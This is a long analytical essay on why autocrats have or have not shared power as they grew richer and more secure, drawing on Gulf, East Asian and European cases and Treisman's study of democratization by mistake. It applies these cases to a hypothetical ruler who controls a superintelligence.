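Kuwait came closest to sharing power. Its citizens receive benefits much like those in Qatar, and from 1963 they elected a national assembly that could question ministers and force them from office. The emir approved the constitution in 1962, the year after Iraq claimed his country. A later emir suspended the assembly in 1986. When Iraq invaded in 1990, the ruling family fled and promised fellow exiles that it would restore the constitution, and Kuwaitis voted again in 1992. On both occasions the family shared power when it badly needed support. This fits the argument that rulers share power out of need, and it counts against the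 view that security leads to elections.

In 2024 the current emir suspended the assembly again, for up to four years. His government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and with it their claim to many of the benefits. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) names Kuwait as one of ten countries newly moving towards autocracy, according to a summary by Democracy Without Borders.

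Migrants do most of the work in all three countries and cannot vote in any of them. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, a worker's right to stay depends on an employer, who traditionally could also stop him from changing jobs or, in some countries, from going home. Many employers confiscated passports or withheld wages. Qatar faced years of foreign criticism as it prepared to host the 2022 World Cup, and between 2018 and 2021 it let most workers leave the country without permission, made it easier to change jobs and set a minimum wage of about $275 a month. Migrants still cannot form unions. When some protested over unpaid wages in August 2022, the police detained at least 60, and the government deported several.

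Gulf economies depend far more on migrants than on citizens, but citizens get most of the benefits, which complicates the idea that rulers look after the people whose work they need. Rulers can easily replace and deport an individual migrant, while a citizen belongs to a family or tribe whose loyalty they value and whose anger they may fear. They may also feel some obligation to their own people. A superintelligence could leave rulers with no reason to fear their citizens, though they might still feel obliged to them.

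### Norway

Norway shows that a state can collect enormous oil revenues and remain free. Its income per head is slightly higher than Qatar's. But Norwegians had a constitution from 1814, governments answerable to parliament from 1884, and votes for both men and women by 1913, decades before oil companies made the first big discovery in Norwegian waters in 1969.

When Norway found oil, its voters could already remove any politician who tried to keep the money. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. Under a guideline that parliament adopted in 2001, governments should spend only about what the fund is expected to earn. Norwegians also pay high taxes on their incomes, so the government still depends on their work.

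A study described in the University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* followed 1,255 leaders in 158 countries from 1950 to 2010 and found that giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose office only in countries with weaker democracy. This supports the view that the effect of oil wealth depends on existing institutions. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can survive sudden wealth, but little evidence about whether an autocrat would give up power after becoming rich. Mexico and Indonesia are more relevant because they were oil-producing autocracies that democratized, though both had far less oil income per head than the Gulf states.

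### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison depends on who receives the money. When foreign companies kept most of the profits, oil did not noticeably protect autocrats. If private or foreign firms owned the AI and paid little tax, it might protect a ruler just as little. An autocrat who controls a superintelligence himself is in the same position as the rulers of oil states after nationalization.

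A ruler with superintelligent abundance would also have far more to give away than the oil monarchs do. Qatar can be generous partly because it has only a few hundred thousand citizens, while Saudi Arabia has many more and has had to cut subsidies and raise taxes. Even if he ruled a billion people, he could give all of them a Qatari standard of living for a tiny fraction of his income. This makes him more likely to provide for them materially, but no more likely to share power.

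Oil states still need migrant workers, and AI could replace them. Rulers would then face no strikes, but Gulf migrants have so little power that this would entrench the rulers only slightly. Automation would also free migrants from abusive employers, although they might lose their jobs and have to go home.

Replacing soldiers and police with machines would matter much more. The shah of Iran had huge oil revenues and a large army, but after a year of mass protests his generals declared the army neutral in February 1979, and the monarchy collapsed. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation that the shah had no alliance with any independent social class. A ruler with obedient machines could rule without such an alliance, which makes entrenchment more likely.

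It might also make him less generous. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending, including 500,000 homes and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not need to buy calm. Whether he spent the money on citizens anyway would depend on whether he cared about them.

Rulers might still fear losing valuable assets, because data centres are as immovable as oil wells and whoever took control of the AI could take everything else. But a former ruler could live in extraordinary luxury on a tiny share of the output, if he could trust his successors to let him keep it.

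AI might bring some of the social change that oil states missed. It could give every citizen an excellent education, and it need not keep women at home. These changes would make citizens more likely to demand freedom and perhaps power. But jobs also give people their own incomes, colleagues and experience of organising, and full automation would take these away from both men and women.

Oil states' dependence on other countries has had mixed effects. American-led armies drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 and restored its autocratic ruling family, but foreign criticism also helped migrants in Qatar. Oil states also need customers, though buyers have seldom made democracy a condition of their purchases. A ruler who could defend himself and produce nearly everything at home could ignore outsiders, which would help entrench his rule and remove one source of pressure for personal freedom.

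Finally, oil can run out, or the world can stop buying it. This prospect helps explain the Saudi reforms, because the crown prince wants an economy that can survive without oil and needs women to work in it. Women's participation in the labour force has roughly doubled since 2017. A ruler with a superintelligence would not need women's labour, and so would not have this reason to free them.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Much of the world was becoming more democratic at the time, so a better measure is the change relative to the trend among these oil producers. By that measure, democracy scores rose about 9 points out of 100 after 15 years, and about 13 points in countries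 that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive.

The countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind countries without oil before the peak. Afterwards they mostly stopped falling further behind, but they did not catch up. This limited improvement came after rulers began to lose their income. Income from a superintelligence would have no comparable peak, and might keep growing for as long as the ruler controlled it.

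## Four Asian regimes after they became richer and more secure

South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China got rich from factories, trade and schooling, whereas the Gulf monarchies got rich from oil that few of their citizens helped to produce. Modernization theory should therefore fit these four much better. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies. Singapore grew richer than either of them without becoming one, and China has become less free since it passed the incomes at which South Korea and Taiwan democratized.

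| | South Korea | Taiwan | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure for reform | 1987 | 1986–87 | 2011 | 1989 |
| Income per head then (1990 dollars) | about $7,000 | about $8,000 | about $30,000 | about $2,000 |
| Who pressed | Students, workers, office staff, opposition parties | An illegal opposition party | Voters | Students and workers |
| What the rulers feared | Revolt and loss of American support | Isolation abroad, unrest at home | A slow loss of votes | The end of party rule |
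| Did they expect to win free elections? | Only against a divided opposition | Yes | Yes | They could not tell |
| What American officials wanted | No military crackdown | Reform | Trade and military access | Trade, after brief sanctions |
| Personal freedom | Grew a little before elections, much more after | Grew along with elections | Wide in private life, narrow in politics | Grew until about 2008, then shrank |

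Dependence on the United States separates the democracies from the autocracies, but income does not. South Korea and Taiwan needed American protection from communist neighbours, and by the mid-1980s American officials wanted both to reform. They asked much less of Singapore, and China did not need American protection.

Four countries are too few to show that this made the difference. South Korea and Taiwan also had opposition parties with experience of fighting elections, though unfair ones. The two cases are not fully separate either, because both regimes changed course within 18 months of February 1986, when crowds drove another American ally, Ferdinand Marcos, out of the Philippines. The four histories can still refute claims about all autocracies, such as the claim that wealth always brings democracy, or that a ruling party never gives up its monopoly while it is still strong.

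### Why a strong party might allow free elections

Slater and Wong (2012), in *Conceding and Thriving*, point out that a military junta that holds free elections leaves office, whereas a ruling party can hold free elections and win them. If the party has governed well for decades, its main weakness may be that nobody freely elected it. Slater and Wong think such a party is likely to concede democracy when three conditions hold:

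- It is strong. It has a capable state, a record of economic growth and a moderate middle class, so it expects to beat any opponent.
- It receives a signal that its power has peaked. This could be a loss of votes in an unfair election, an economic crisis, protests that question its right to rule, or a threat by a foreign patron to withdraw support.
- Its top leader decides that democracy is the more lasting way to keep power.

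A ruling party at the height of its power has little reason to risk democratizing, and one that waits too long may lose the election and face revenge. Slater and Wong call the time in between the "bittersweet spot".

Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022) notes that Taiwan is regarded as the model case of democratization. The Kuomintang had ruled the island under martial law since 1949, when it lost the Chinese civil war. In 1979 the United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan's government to recognise Beijing, but kept selling Taiwan weapons. Five years later, gangsters working with Taiwan's military intelligence murdered a writer in California who had criticised the government, and some members of Congress began to question the arms sales.

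In September 1986 Taiwanese activists founded the Democratic Progressive Party, although new parties were illegal. President Chiang Ching-kuo decided not to arrest them. A few weeks later he announced that he would end martial law, and he did so in July 1987. The review site Inside Story lists the end of the Cold War among the pressures on the KMT, but the Berlin Wall did not fall until 1989, so it can only have affected later reforms.

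The KMT had good reason for confidence. It won about two-thirds of the vote in December 1986, and it opened the system gradually. Legislators elected in mainland China in the 1940s kept their seats until 1991. The party's candidate, Lee Teng-hui, won the first direct presidential election in 1996 despite Chinese military threats meant to frighten voters away from him. He received 54% of the vote, which the Wilson Quarterly calls unexpectedly high. The party lost the presidency in 2000 but won it back in 2008. Chiang took little personal risk, because he was seriously ill and died in January 1988.

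### South Korea in June 1987

South Korea fits the argument less well. General Chun Doo-hwan took power after an assassin killed the previous dictator in 1979, and in May 1980 his soldiers killed hundreds of people in the city of Gwangju. His party won only 35% of the vote in the 1985 legislative election. In January 1987 police tortured a student to death, and in April Chun cut off talks about changing the constitution. On 10 June his party nominated his old friend Roh Tae-woo to be the next president. An electoral college would have chosen Roh without a popular vote.

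Huge protests followed, and office workers joined the students. On 19 June Chun ordered the army to prepare to move in, then cancelled the order within hours. That day the American ambassador gave him a letter from President Reagan urging restraint, and warned him that martial law would endanger the alliance. Seoul was also due to host the Olympics the next year. On 29 June Roh accepted direct presidential elections and a freer press, and agreed to let the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung return to politics.

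Roh won in December with 36.6% of the vote. Kim Dae-jung and his rival Kim Young-sam shared 55%, so a single opposition candidate would probably have won. Slater and Wong say that a party is most likely to concede democracy when it expects a large majority. Roh's party could not expect one and could only hope that its opponents would split the vote.

Slater and Wong can reply that the protests and Reagan's letter were the signals their theory calls for. But then their explanation is hard to distinguish from the simpler one that the rulers gave way because they were afraid. Both explanations are consistent with what happened in June 1987, but they differ over what would have happened if the opposition had united behind one candidate. If confidence was essential, Chun would have been more likely to send in the army, whereas if fear was enough, he would have conceded anyway.

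It is clearer that conceding was safer for the party than for its leaders. Roh's party merged with Kim Young-sam's in 1990, and the merged party held the presidency until 1998. But in 1996, under Kim's presidency, a court convicted Chun and Roh of mutiny and treason, and each spent about two years in prison. An adviser serving a ruler rather than his party would have to warn him about the risk of prosecution.

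Some personal freedoms came before rulers shared power. Chun ended a midnight curfew in 1982, while his police were still torturing dissidents. Most other freedoms came with or after the elections. South Koreans could not travel abroad freely until 1989, and Taiwan lifted its ban on new newspapers in 1988. The Hoover Institution reports that South Korea's freedom rating rose from 33 out of 100 in 1974 to 84 in 1995.

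Even so, Denney (2013) argues in *The Strength to Concede in Developmental Asia* that authoritarian politics lingers in South Korea. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Legislators climbed fences to reach the chamber and voted down the declaration within hours, helped by soldiers who were slow to follow orders. Machines that obeyed the president might have kept the legislators out.

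Superintelligence would make one of Slater and Wong's conditions for concession easier to meet and the other impossible. A party that had made everyone rich, and had a superhuman campaign adviser, could be more confident than the KMT that it would win free elections. But it would never receive a signal that its power had peaked, because no foreign patron could threaten it, protests could not endanger it, and its economy might grow without a crisis. On their account, such a party could safely concede but would have no strategic reason to do so.

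### How Singapore's ruling party kept control

In Singapore, a confident ruling party has seen only weak signs that its hold on power is slipping. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959. Treisman points out that it did not share power even after the prime minister changed in 1990, when income per head was about $14,000.

Singapore holds real elections and officials count the votes honestly, but the PAP gains its advantage before polling day. Most seats are in districts where voters choose between teams of candidates and the winning team takes every seat. In 2011 the PAP won 60% of the vote and 93% of the seats. Ministers have sued opponents for defamation and won damages large enough to bankrupt some of them, and a bankrupt cannot sit in parliament. Newspapers need a government licence, and since 2019 ministers have been able to order corrections to online statements they consider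 false. About four in five residents live in flats built by the state, and in the 1990s the government promised that districts that supported it would be renovated first.

Singapore's government has used harsher methods, mostly in its first decades. It held Chia Thye Poh, a left-wing member of parliament, without trial from 1966 to 1989. Since then it has seldom needed to jail opponents for long. In the Review of Democracy interview *Democracy Depends on Those Who Are Harder to Fool* (2022), Treisman counts its leaders among rulers who monopolise power mainly by manipulating information and use much less violence than earlier dictators.

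Singaporeans can travel, worship, trade and choose their careers with little interference, and in 2022 parliament repealed a ban on sex between men. But they need a permit for almost any political demonstration, even by one person. Freedom House rates the country Partly Free. Foreign governments have done little to change this. In 1988 Singapore expelled an American diplomat whom it accused of encouraging the opposition, and two years later it agreed to let American forces use its bases.

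After the 2011 election, the worst result since independence for Singapore's People's Action Party (PAP), Slater and Wong judged that the party was ideally placed to democratize and still thrive. Instead it slowed immigration, cut ministers' pay, built more flats and spent more on health care. Its share of the vote rose to 70% in 2015, and in 2025 it won 66% of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats. Voters were better provided for while the party kept nearly all the power, and superintelligent abundance would make this response far cheaper.

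Singapore is a city-state of about six million people, and its government can supervise housing, schools and newspapers more closely than a large country's could. It still shows that a party can be rich, competent and almost certain to win, yet decline to compete on equal terms. Slater and Wong's *From Development to Democracy* (2022) puts great weight on whether rulers are confident of victory and stability. Singapore's ruling People's Action Party (PAP) is presumably confident of both, so confidence alone does not produce free elections.

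### Forecasts that growth would make China free

Many Western politicians expected China to follow South Korea and Taiwan. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, saw "an unstoppable momentum" toward democracy there, but the Centre for Independent Studies (2015), which quotes him, judged such confidence premature. In 1996 Henry Rowen, a Stanford economist, observed that Freedom House rated every country with an income of at least $8,000 per head, apart from oil exporters, at least Partly Free, and he expected China to join them by about 2015. In *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?*, Rowen (2007) kept that date and added that China would be fully Free by 2025.

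Rowen assumed that China's income per head would grow by 7% a year until 2015 and 5% a year afterwards, and that its average adult would have almost eight years of schooling by 2025. Income grew slightly faster, and adults now have about eight years of schooling on average.

Rowen's political forecast was wrong. Freedom House gave China 17 points out of 100 in 2015 and 9 in 2025. On its older scales, where 7 is the worst score, China still gets 7 for political rights and 6 for civil liberties, as it did when Rowen wrote. Freedom House still rates China Not Free in 2026. V-Dem gives it about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 index of liberal democracy and classes it as a closed autocracy.

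Rowen may have been wrong partly about timing. He cited the economist Robert Barro's finding that political freedom takes about two decades to catch up with economic and social conditions. On Rowen's projections, China would have passed $8,000 in about 2011, so a 20-year lag would put political freedom there at about 2031. *The Longest March* (2018) reran his model and found that it did not predict democracy in China before 2030–35.

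This defends the model, but the direction of change still counts against it, because a country on its way to being Free by the early 2030s should have become somewhat freer by now. The rule also had exceptions from the start. The Chicago Tribune quotes Rowen as saying that in 2005 every country above $8,000 was Free, apart from oil states and Singapore. He treated Singapore as too small to matter, but China's leaders have studied it as a model.

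One failed forecast does not refute modernization theory as a whole, since even Treisman's estimates are consistent with many autocracies doubling their income without any political change. In *How Will China Democratize?*, Pei replied to Rowen at the time that it was too early to name a date and that nobody should underestimate the party's will and skill in holding on to power.

In *How Development Leads to Democracy*, Inglehart and Welzel (2009) were more careful than Rowen and set no date for China to become a democracy. They reported that the Chinese public's emphasis on free choice and participation was approaching the level at which South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Poland had become democracies. But they said that national democratic institutions would not emerge as long as the Communist Party controlled the army and security forces. The party still controls both, so that part of their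 argument has not been disproved.

But they also wrote that changes in China and Russia made more liberal and democratic systems likely "in the coming years". Both countries have since become more repressive. Inglehart and Welzel expected repression to become damaging, because it demoralises people and discourages the independent thinking that advanced industries need. China has nonetheless built some of the world's leading technology companies while tightening control. If AI did most of the thinking, a ruler would need independent-minded workers even less.

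### Control under Xi Jinping

China's largest movement for political reform came when the country was still poor. In spring 1989 students and workers filled Tiananmen Square in Beijing and protested in many other cities. The Communist Party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, favoured talks, but other leaders removed him and sent in troops, who killed hundreds of people and possibly thousands. Western governments imposed sanctions, but trade soon recovered, and in 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization with American support.

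Over the next two decades the party gave people much more personal freedom without sharing power. Most Chinese became free to choose their own jobs, move to another city, start a business and travel abroad. Newspapers exposed local corruption, and lawyers sued officials. Rowen was right about these changes, which he expected to continue and eventually reach national politics.

The party had begun to reverse some of them before Xi Jinping became its leader in 2012, and he went much further. In 2013 the party told officials to combat ideas such as constitutional democracy and press freedom. In 2015 police detained or questioned about 300 lawyers and activists. From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang put perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. In 2018 the legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit. In 2020 Beijing imposed a security law on Hong Kong, and courts have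 used it to jail most of the city's leading democrats.

China under Xi was far richer and better armed than in 1989, and no organised opposition had survived. Xi's repression is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that rulers repress less as they become safer. But Xi may not feel safe. In a speech soon after he took office, he blamed the Soviet Communist Party's collapse on a loss of belief and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist. He has since purged ministers and many of his most senior generals, including some he had promoted himself.

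That reply defends the argument from security only if a ruler's fear would fade once the danger was gone. Much of Xi's fear seems to come from the fall of the Soviet Communist Party, and a ruler with superintelligence could remember that too. But he could also ask a superhuman adviser how likely a revolt was, and trust the answer more than he trusts his generals.

China's rulers sometimes respond to public pressure over daily life. In November 2022 crowds in several cities protested against strict pandemic controls, and some called on Xi to resign. Within weeks the government dropped most of the controls, though the protests were only one of its reasons. Police tracked down and detained some of the protesters. People could leave their homes and travel again, but they gained no say in later government decisions.

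Slater and Wong suggested in 2012 that the Communist Party would be more likely to concede democracy after becoming stronger than after a crisis. It has since become stronger but has not democratized. Their theory also explains why it might hesitate. Without partly competitive elections like those Taiwan had, the party cannot easily tell whether it would win a free election or whether its popularity has begun to fall.

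### Why opening an economy can increase repression

China is one of many autocracies that freed their markets but maintained or increased repression. José Kaire, a political scientist at Arizona State University, offers an explanation in an interview that *Fortune* republished in July 2026. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) recalls that economists such as Milton Friedman expected people to be freer to oppose the state once they no longer depended on it for jobs and credit. Kaire agrees that privatisation and foreign trade can strengthen outsiders, and thinks this is why they alarm the party officials and generals around the ruler.

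The ruler then has to satisfy two groups. Foreign governments and lenders want him to open the economy, while regime insiders fear that newly rich businessmen or opposition leaders will push them aside. If the insiders are strong enough to remove him, he compensates them by cracking down on their rivals. In Kaire's example, Mexican presidents got party bosses to accept economic reform by repressing an opposition they had long tolerated. If the insiders are weak, the ruler can open the economy without compensating them.

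The underlying study, *Compensating Autocratic Elites* (Kaire 2019), tested this statistically across the world's autocracies. Economic opening went with more repression where the ruler faced a real risk of rebellion by insiders. Kaire says in the interview that about half of all autocracies followed such a path after opening their economies, but he also says that most of the dictatorships that opened up followed it. Either estimate would make the pattern common, though neither measures how much repression the opening caused.

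A rise in repression need not be permanent. Kaire names Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal as countries where human rights abuses increased after economic opening. The ruling parties in all three later lost national elections and left office, in 2000 in Mexico and Senegal and in 2018 in Malaysia.

If Kaire is right, autocrats today repress outsiders partly to benefit the insiders whose support they need, and a ruler with obedient machines could stop doing so. He would not need generals to protect him or party bosses to run the provinces, so he could let outsiders prosper and speak more freely. This somewhat supports the prediction that a secure ruler would allow more personal freedom. But the same insiders are often the only people who can limit or remove him, so he would also share less power.

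Xi's record suggests that losing this motive may not be enough to make a ruler liberalize. He has weakened the party's other leaders more than any Chinese ruler since Mao Zedong, and repression has grown. Kaire thinks AI may weaken them further, because a new source of wealth lets a leader bring in allies who depend on him. He notes that one of Xi's closest allies heads the commission that oversees the sector, and that the state promotes AI firms that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining entrepreneurs who are more independent.

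## Whether past democracies came by choice or by mistake

Slater and Wong describe Taiwan's ruling party as choosing democracy from a position of strength. Many of the party's own veterans disagreed. They expelled Lee Teng-hui after he left the presidency in 2000, and Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, lists him among reformers whose colleagues came to see them as traitors. A superintelligent adviser would presumably keep rulers from losing power by accident, but they might still choose to give it up.

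### How often rulers chose democracy

Treisman studied every democratization he could identify between 1800 and 2015. Scholars disagree about what counts as one, so he used eight definitions. Some require a large, fast move toward democracy, such as a rise of six points on the 21-point Polity scale within three years. Others require a country to cross a threshold, such as holding free and competitive elections in which at least half of all men can vote. The rest require both.

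Together the definitions produced 316 episodes. Treisman dropped 46 because he could find no democratic reform that matched them. His *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020) gives the example of Cuba, which one dataset counted as newly democratic in 1909 only because American troops had left. Each definition covers between 51 and 183 of the remaining 270 episodes.

For each episode he wrote a summary of events, using more than 2,000 histories, memoirs, newspapers, diplomatic cables and other sources in all. He then rated how well the evidence fitted five theories in which rulers share power deliberately:

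- to assure the poor of a share of future wealth, and so prevent a revolution
- to persuade citizens to fight in a war
- to gain voters against a rival faction
- to make politicians provide public services instead of favours
- to end a long deadlock between social groups

He also rated whether each of ten kinds of mistake had contributed, from 1 ("very probably no") to 5 ("very probably yes"). His main results count only the 4s and 5s.

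Between 22% and 39% of cases fitted at least one of the five theories, depending on the definition of democratization. Compromise after a deadlock fitted the most, at 16% on average. The threat of revolution fitted about 5%, most clearly South Africa in 1994. Popular unrest came before at least three-quarters of democratizations, but often the protesters overthrew the ruler and his successors brought in the reforms. Mistakes by rulers contributed to democratization in 67% to 85% of cases.

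These figures overlap because a ruler can make a mistake and then bargain, so Treisman also sorted the cases into three separate paths. On average, 74% involved a mistake, 23% were deliberate, and in 3% the ruler fell without making a clear mistake.

Even 23% is too high an estimate of how often rulers freely chose democracy, because it includes every case in which the ruler was still in office when the reforms began and had made no clear mistake. In about two-thirds of these cases, the ruler acted for reasons outside the five theories, including foreign occupation and international pressure.

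### What counts as a mistake

In this study, a mistake is a choice that gives the ruler a worse expected result than another choice he could have made. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Treisman gives the example of a ruler choosing between an option with a 20% chance of saving his regime and one with a 10% chance. Choosing the 10% option is usually a mistake, but a ruler who chooses the 20% option and still loses hasn't made one. Giving up power to avoid bloodshed isn't a mistake either if the ruler cares more about that than about keeping power.

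Some mistakes are errors of information, where the ruler reasons well from false or vague beliefs. Others are errors of calculation, where he picks the worse option despite accurate beliefs. The ten kinds of mistake can involve either.

| Mistake | Average share of democratizations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or police | 26% | Serbian officers murdered their king in 1903 |
| Violence that backfired | 22% | Police shootings in Bangladesh, 1990 |
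| Mishandling a vote | 22% | Pinochet in Chile |
| Domestic policy failure | 18% | Haiti's dictator televised his wife's lavish ball |
| Foreign policy failure | 17% | Galtieri in Argentina |
| Splitting civilian supporters | 15% | Perón's fight with the Church in Argentina, 1955 |
| Refusing concessions | 13% | Louis-Philippe in France |
| Too little repression or surveillance | 12% | Plots that the police failed to detect |
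| Conceding too much | 10% | Gorbachev in the Soviet Union |
| Trusting a secret reformer or a weak successor | 8% | Franco in Spain |

The shares add up to more than 100% because half of the episodes involved at least two mistakes.

General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's military government, was determined not to hold elections. In 1982 he invaded the Falkland Islands, hoping to distract Argentines from economic trouble and human rights abuses. He mistakenly thought Britain was very unlikely to fight. Britain sent a fleet and won within about three months. Galtieri resigned, and his successor saw no option but to return the country to civilian rule.

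General Augusto Pinochet was certain that Chileans would vote to extend his rule in the 1988 plebiscite. His team had watched Ferdinand Marcos disgrace himself with a fraudulent election in the Philippines two years earlier, and decided that their best defence was to make fraud impossible. The vote was honest, and Pinochet lost. Other members of the junta said that he then demanded a state of emergency, which they refused.

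King Louis-Philippe of France had better information than either general but did not use it. In February 1848 his government banned a banquet organised by reformers, and protests spread through Paris. Adolphe Thiers, whom he had asked to form a new government, begged him to extend the vote from about 0.5% of the population to 0.8%. The king refused because he feared losing his majority in parliament. He then lost the throne and fled to England. A provisional government held an election in which nearly all men could vote.

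Mikhail Gorbachev's case is harder to classify as a choice or a mistake. He wanted a humane socialism led by a stronger Communist Party, within the Soviet Union's existing borders. But his reforms set off conflicts he could not control, the party lost its monopoly on power, and the country broke up. From the point of view of the colleagues who had made him leader, choosing him was a mistake. One member of the Politburo, the party's top committee, wrote that they realised what was happening "far too late".

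### How much the study can show

Treisman examined only transitions that happened. Autocrats who stayed in power may have made mistakes just as often, and without studying them we cannot tell how much a mistake raises the chance of democracy. He acknowledges this and makes no general causal claim. He also counted a choice as a mistake if a better one would have improved the regime's odds of survival, even if the regime might still have fallen. The 74% may therefore include democracies that would have emerged without a mistake.

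The ratings also depend on judgment. A research assistant independently rated 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources and, like Treisman, found mistakes in 12 of them, but the two agreed much less about which mistakes the rulers had made. Treisman saw a major domestic policy failure in 14% of these episodes, while the assistant saw one in 50%. Treisman takes this as a sign that his own ratings were cautious. It could also mean that mistakes are easy to find once you know that a ruler fell.

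The overall result holds up fairly well when he changes the criteria. Mistakes contributed to 77% of the democratizations that lasted and 81% of those with the best sources. They also became more common, contributing to 59% of cases before 1927 and 79% after 1962. They contributed to 61% to 63% of reforms that moved a country toward democracy but stopped short of it. His measures mostly track elections and limits on rulers, so the study provides little evidence about autocrats who gave their citizens only money or private freedoms.

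Mistakes also lead to democracy only under the right conditions. In Asterisk, Treisman writes that a dictator's blunder in a poor country is more likely to produce another dictator. This fits conditional modernization theory, with mistakes supplying many of the triggers. Even in France the results were short-lived. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, in the Journal of Democracy, recounts that Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte gained power and began gutting the new institutions within a year.

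### Rulers who gave up power willingly

Treisman names Frederick VII of Denmark as a ruler who consciously chose reform. He inherited an absolute monarchy in January 1848, along with a conservative cabinet his father had picked to preserve it. Two months later, with revolutions spreading across Europe, about 2,500 people met in a Copenhagen theatre and called for a free constitution.

The king had good reason to be afraid, whichever account of his decision is right. The National Museum of Denmark says that he accepted their demand for a new government the next day. Aarhus University's *Revolution, constitutional struggles and mass politics* says that he sent for the liberal leaders only after a letter of 22 March convinced him that open rebellion had broken out in Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies he also ruled.

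Frederick's later conduct is better evidence that he gave up absolute power willingly. By 1850 rulers elsewhere in Europe were crushing revolutions and repealing constitutions, but Denmark kept its 1849 constitution. Aarhus University attributes this mainly to Frederick's reluctance to be an absolute monarch. A ruler who had conceded only out of fear would have had good reason to revoke it.

Frederick kept the power to appoint and dismiss ministers, and no bill became law without his signature. About 15% of the population gained the vote. His successor, Christian IX, kept conservatives in government against the wishes of the elected lower house until 1901. The 1849 reform therefore counts as a democratization under only two of Treisman's eight definitions.

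Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, was under much less pressure. His father had created a national assembly in 1953. According to a magazine article reproduced in Facts and Details' *Jigme Singye Wangchuck (King of Bhutan from 1972 to 2006)*, he gave up absolute power in 1998 and later sent every household a draft constitution that allowed for his impeachment. He abdicated in December 2006, aged 51. International IDEA's *Bhutan* credits him with starting the transition, which led to the first parliamentary elections in 2008. His son, who was king by then, carried the plan through.

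Haidar, in *Bhutan and the Fourth King*, writes that the king left at the peak of his power because of what he believed Bhutan needed for a secure future. Haidar is a sympathetic source, a former Indian ambassador to Bhutan writing in a book called *The Bodhisattva King*. The king did have reason to worry about the future. Bhutan is a small country between India and China, India had absorbed the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim in 1975, and by 2006 a revolt was bringing down the monarchy in Nepal. The king also argued that a country should not depend on whoever happens to be born its king.

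His family kept the throne, and the king still commands the armed forces, though he must retire at 65. The fourth king shared power with some of his people but persecuted others. In the early 1990s his government drove around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people out of the country, and they had no vote in 2008.

In Spain, Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him, filled official bodies with hardliners to keep the system going, and boasted that everything was "tied up, and well tied". But Juan Carlos wanted to preserve the monarchy and cared little about the dictatorship. He had reason to think the two could not both survive, since his grandfather had lost the Spanish throne in 1931 and Greek voters had abolished his brother-in-law's monarchy in 1974. His prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, dismantled the regime from within. Juan Carlos gave up the powers he had inherited from Franco and kept his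 crown.

Treisman codes Spain as a democratization by mistake. The mistake was Franco's in naming Juan Carlos his successor, and Juan Carlos then chose to democratize. A reformer can often come to power in an autocracy only because the people who put him there misjudged him, so an AI that was good at reading people's intentions would also keep out some of the rulers most likely to share power deliberately. Hereditary monarchies have less opportunity to screen out reformers, since the heir usually takes the throne whatever he believes.

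### Whether an AI adviser would prevent democracy

BloombergQuint's *History Is Filled With Self Destructing Dictators*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study, calls the list of errors "a useful handbook for authoritarians". A superintelligence would give them far better advice. It could have warned Galtieri that Britain would fight and told Pinochet how Chileans would vote. Rulers are often badly informed because people are afraid to tell them the truth, and an AI need not have that fear.

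An AI could keep many of these mistakes from bringing a ruler down without having to persuade him of anything. The most common mistake is alienating the army or police, and a ruler whose machines did the fighting could do that safely. Louis-Philippe ignored good advice from Thiers and might have ignored an AI's too, but with obedient machines guarding the palace, he would probably have stayed in power anyway.

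Of 100 typical democratizations, 74 involved a mistake. Another three were revolutions that no choice by the ruler would have prevented, though machines might be able to stop them. The other 23 were deliberate. About 15 of these had causes outside the five theories, many of them foreign. The remaining eight or so fit theories that mostly assume the ruler needs soldiers, fears a revolt or faces a rival he cannot defeat. That leaves very few cases in which a completely secure ruler would have had the same reason to act. This estimate is crude, because some rulers who avoided one mistake would have made another, or chosen reform later. But it suggests that an AI that prevented errors would remove the most common historical route to democracy, and that secure rulers would have fewer reasons to democratize deliberately.

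Autocrats who make fewer mistakes might still allow more personal freedom. In 1964 Sudan's military ruler, General Ibrahim Abboud, allowed campus debates so that students could vent their frustration, and he was out of office within weeks. Other autocrats can learn from such cases to allow no open debate at all. A ruler whose AI could identify which freedoms wouldn't threaten his rule might permit much more debate than Abboud did. With such an adviser, Gorbachev might have achieved the humane socialism he wanted, in which the press was freer and the Communist Party stayed in charge.

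One reply is that an AI with good foresight would also show rulers the benefits of reform, since refusing concessions is one of the ten mistakes. Good advice would have led Louis-Philippe to share more power than he did, and a gradual widening of the vote might have lasted longer than the democracy that Bonaparte soon destroyed. But the AI would have advised him to give the vote to only 0.8% of the population, because that was probably enough to restore calm. An adviser whose job is to keep a king on his throne has no reason to recommend more than that, or to recommend widening the vote at all if nobody can threaten him.

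With foresight, a ruler could also see benefits unrelated to his own survival, as the king of Bhutan seems to have done. Yet superintelligence would weaken the motives of all three rulers who liberalized willingly. Frederick disliked the role of absolute monarch, but an AI could do most of the work for him. Juan Carlos wanted to save his throne, and machines could protect it without elections. The king of Bhutan worried about what a bad successor might do, and an AI might offer a way to choose a good successor or restrain a bad one.

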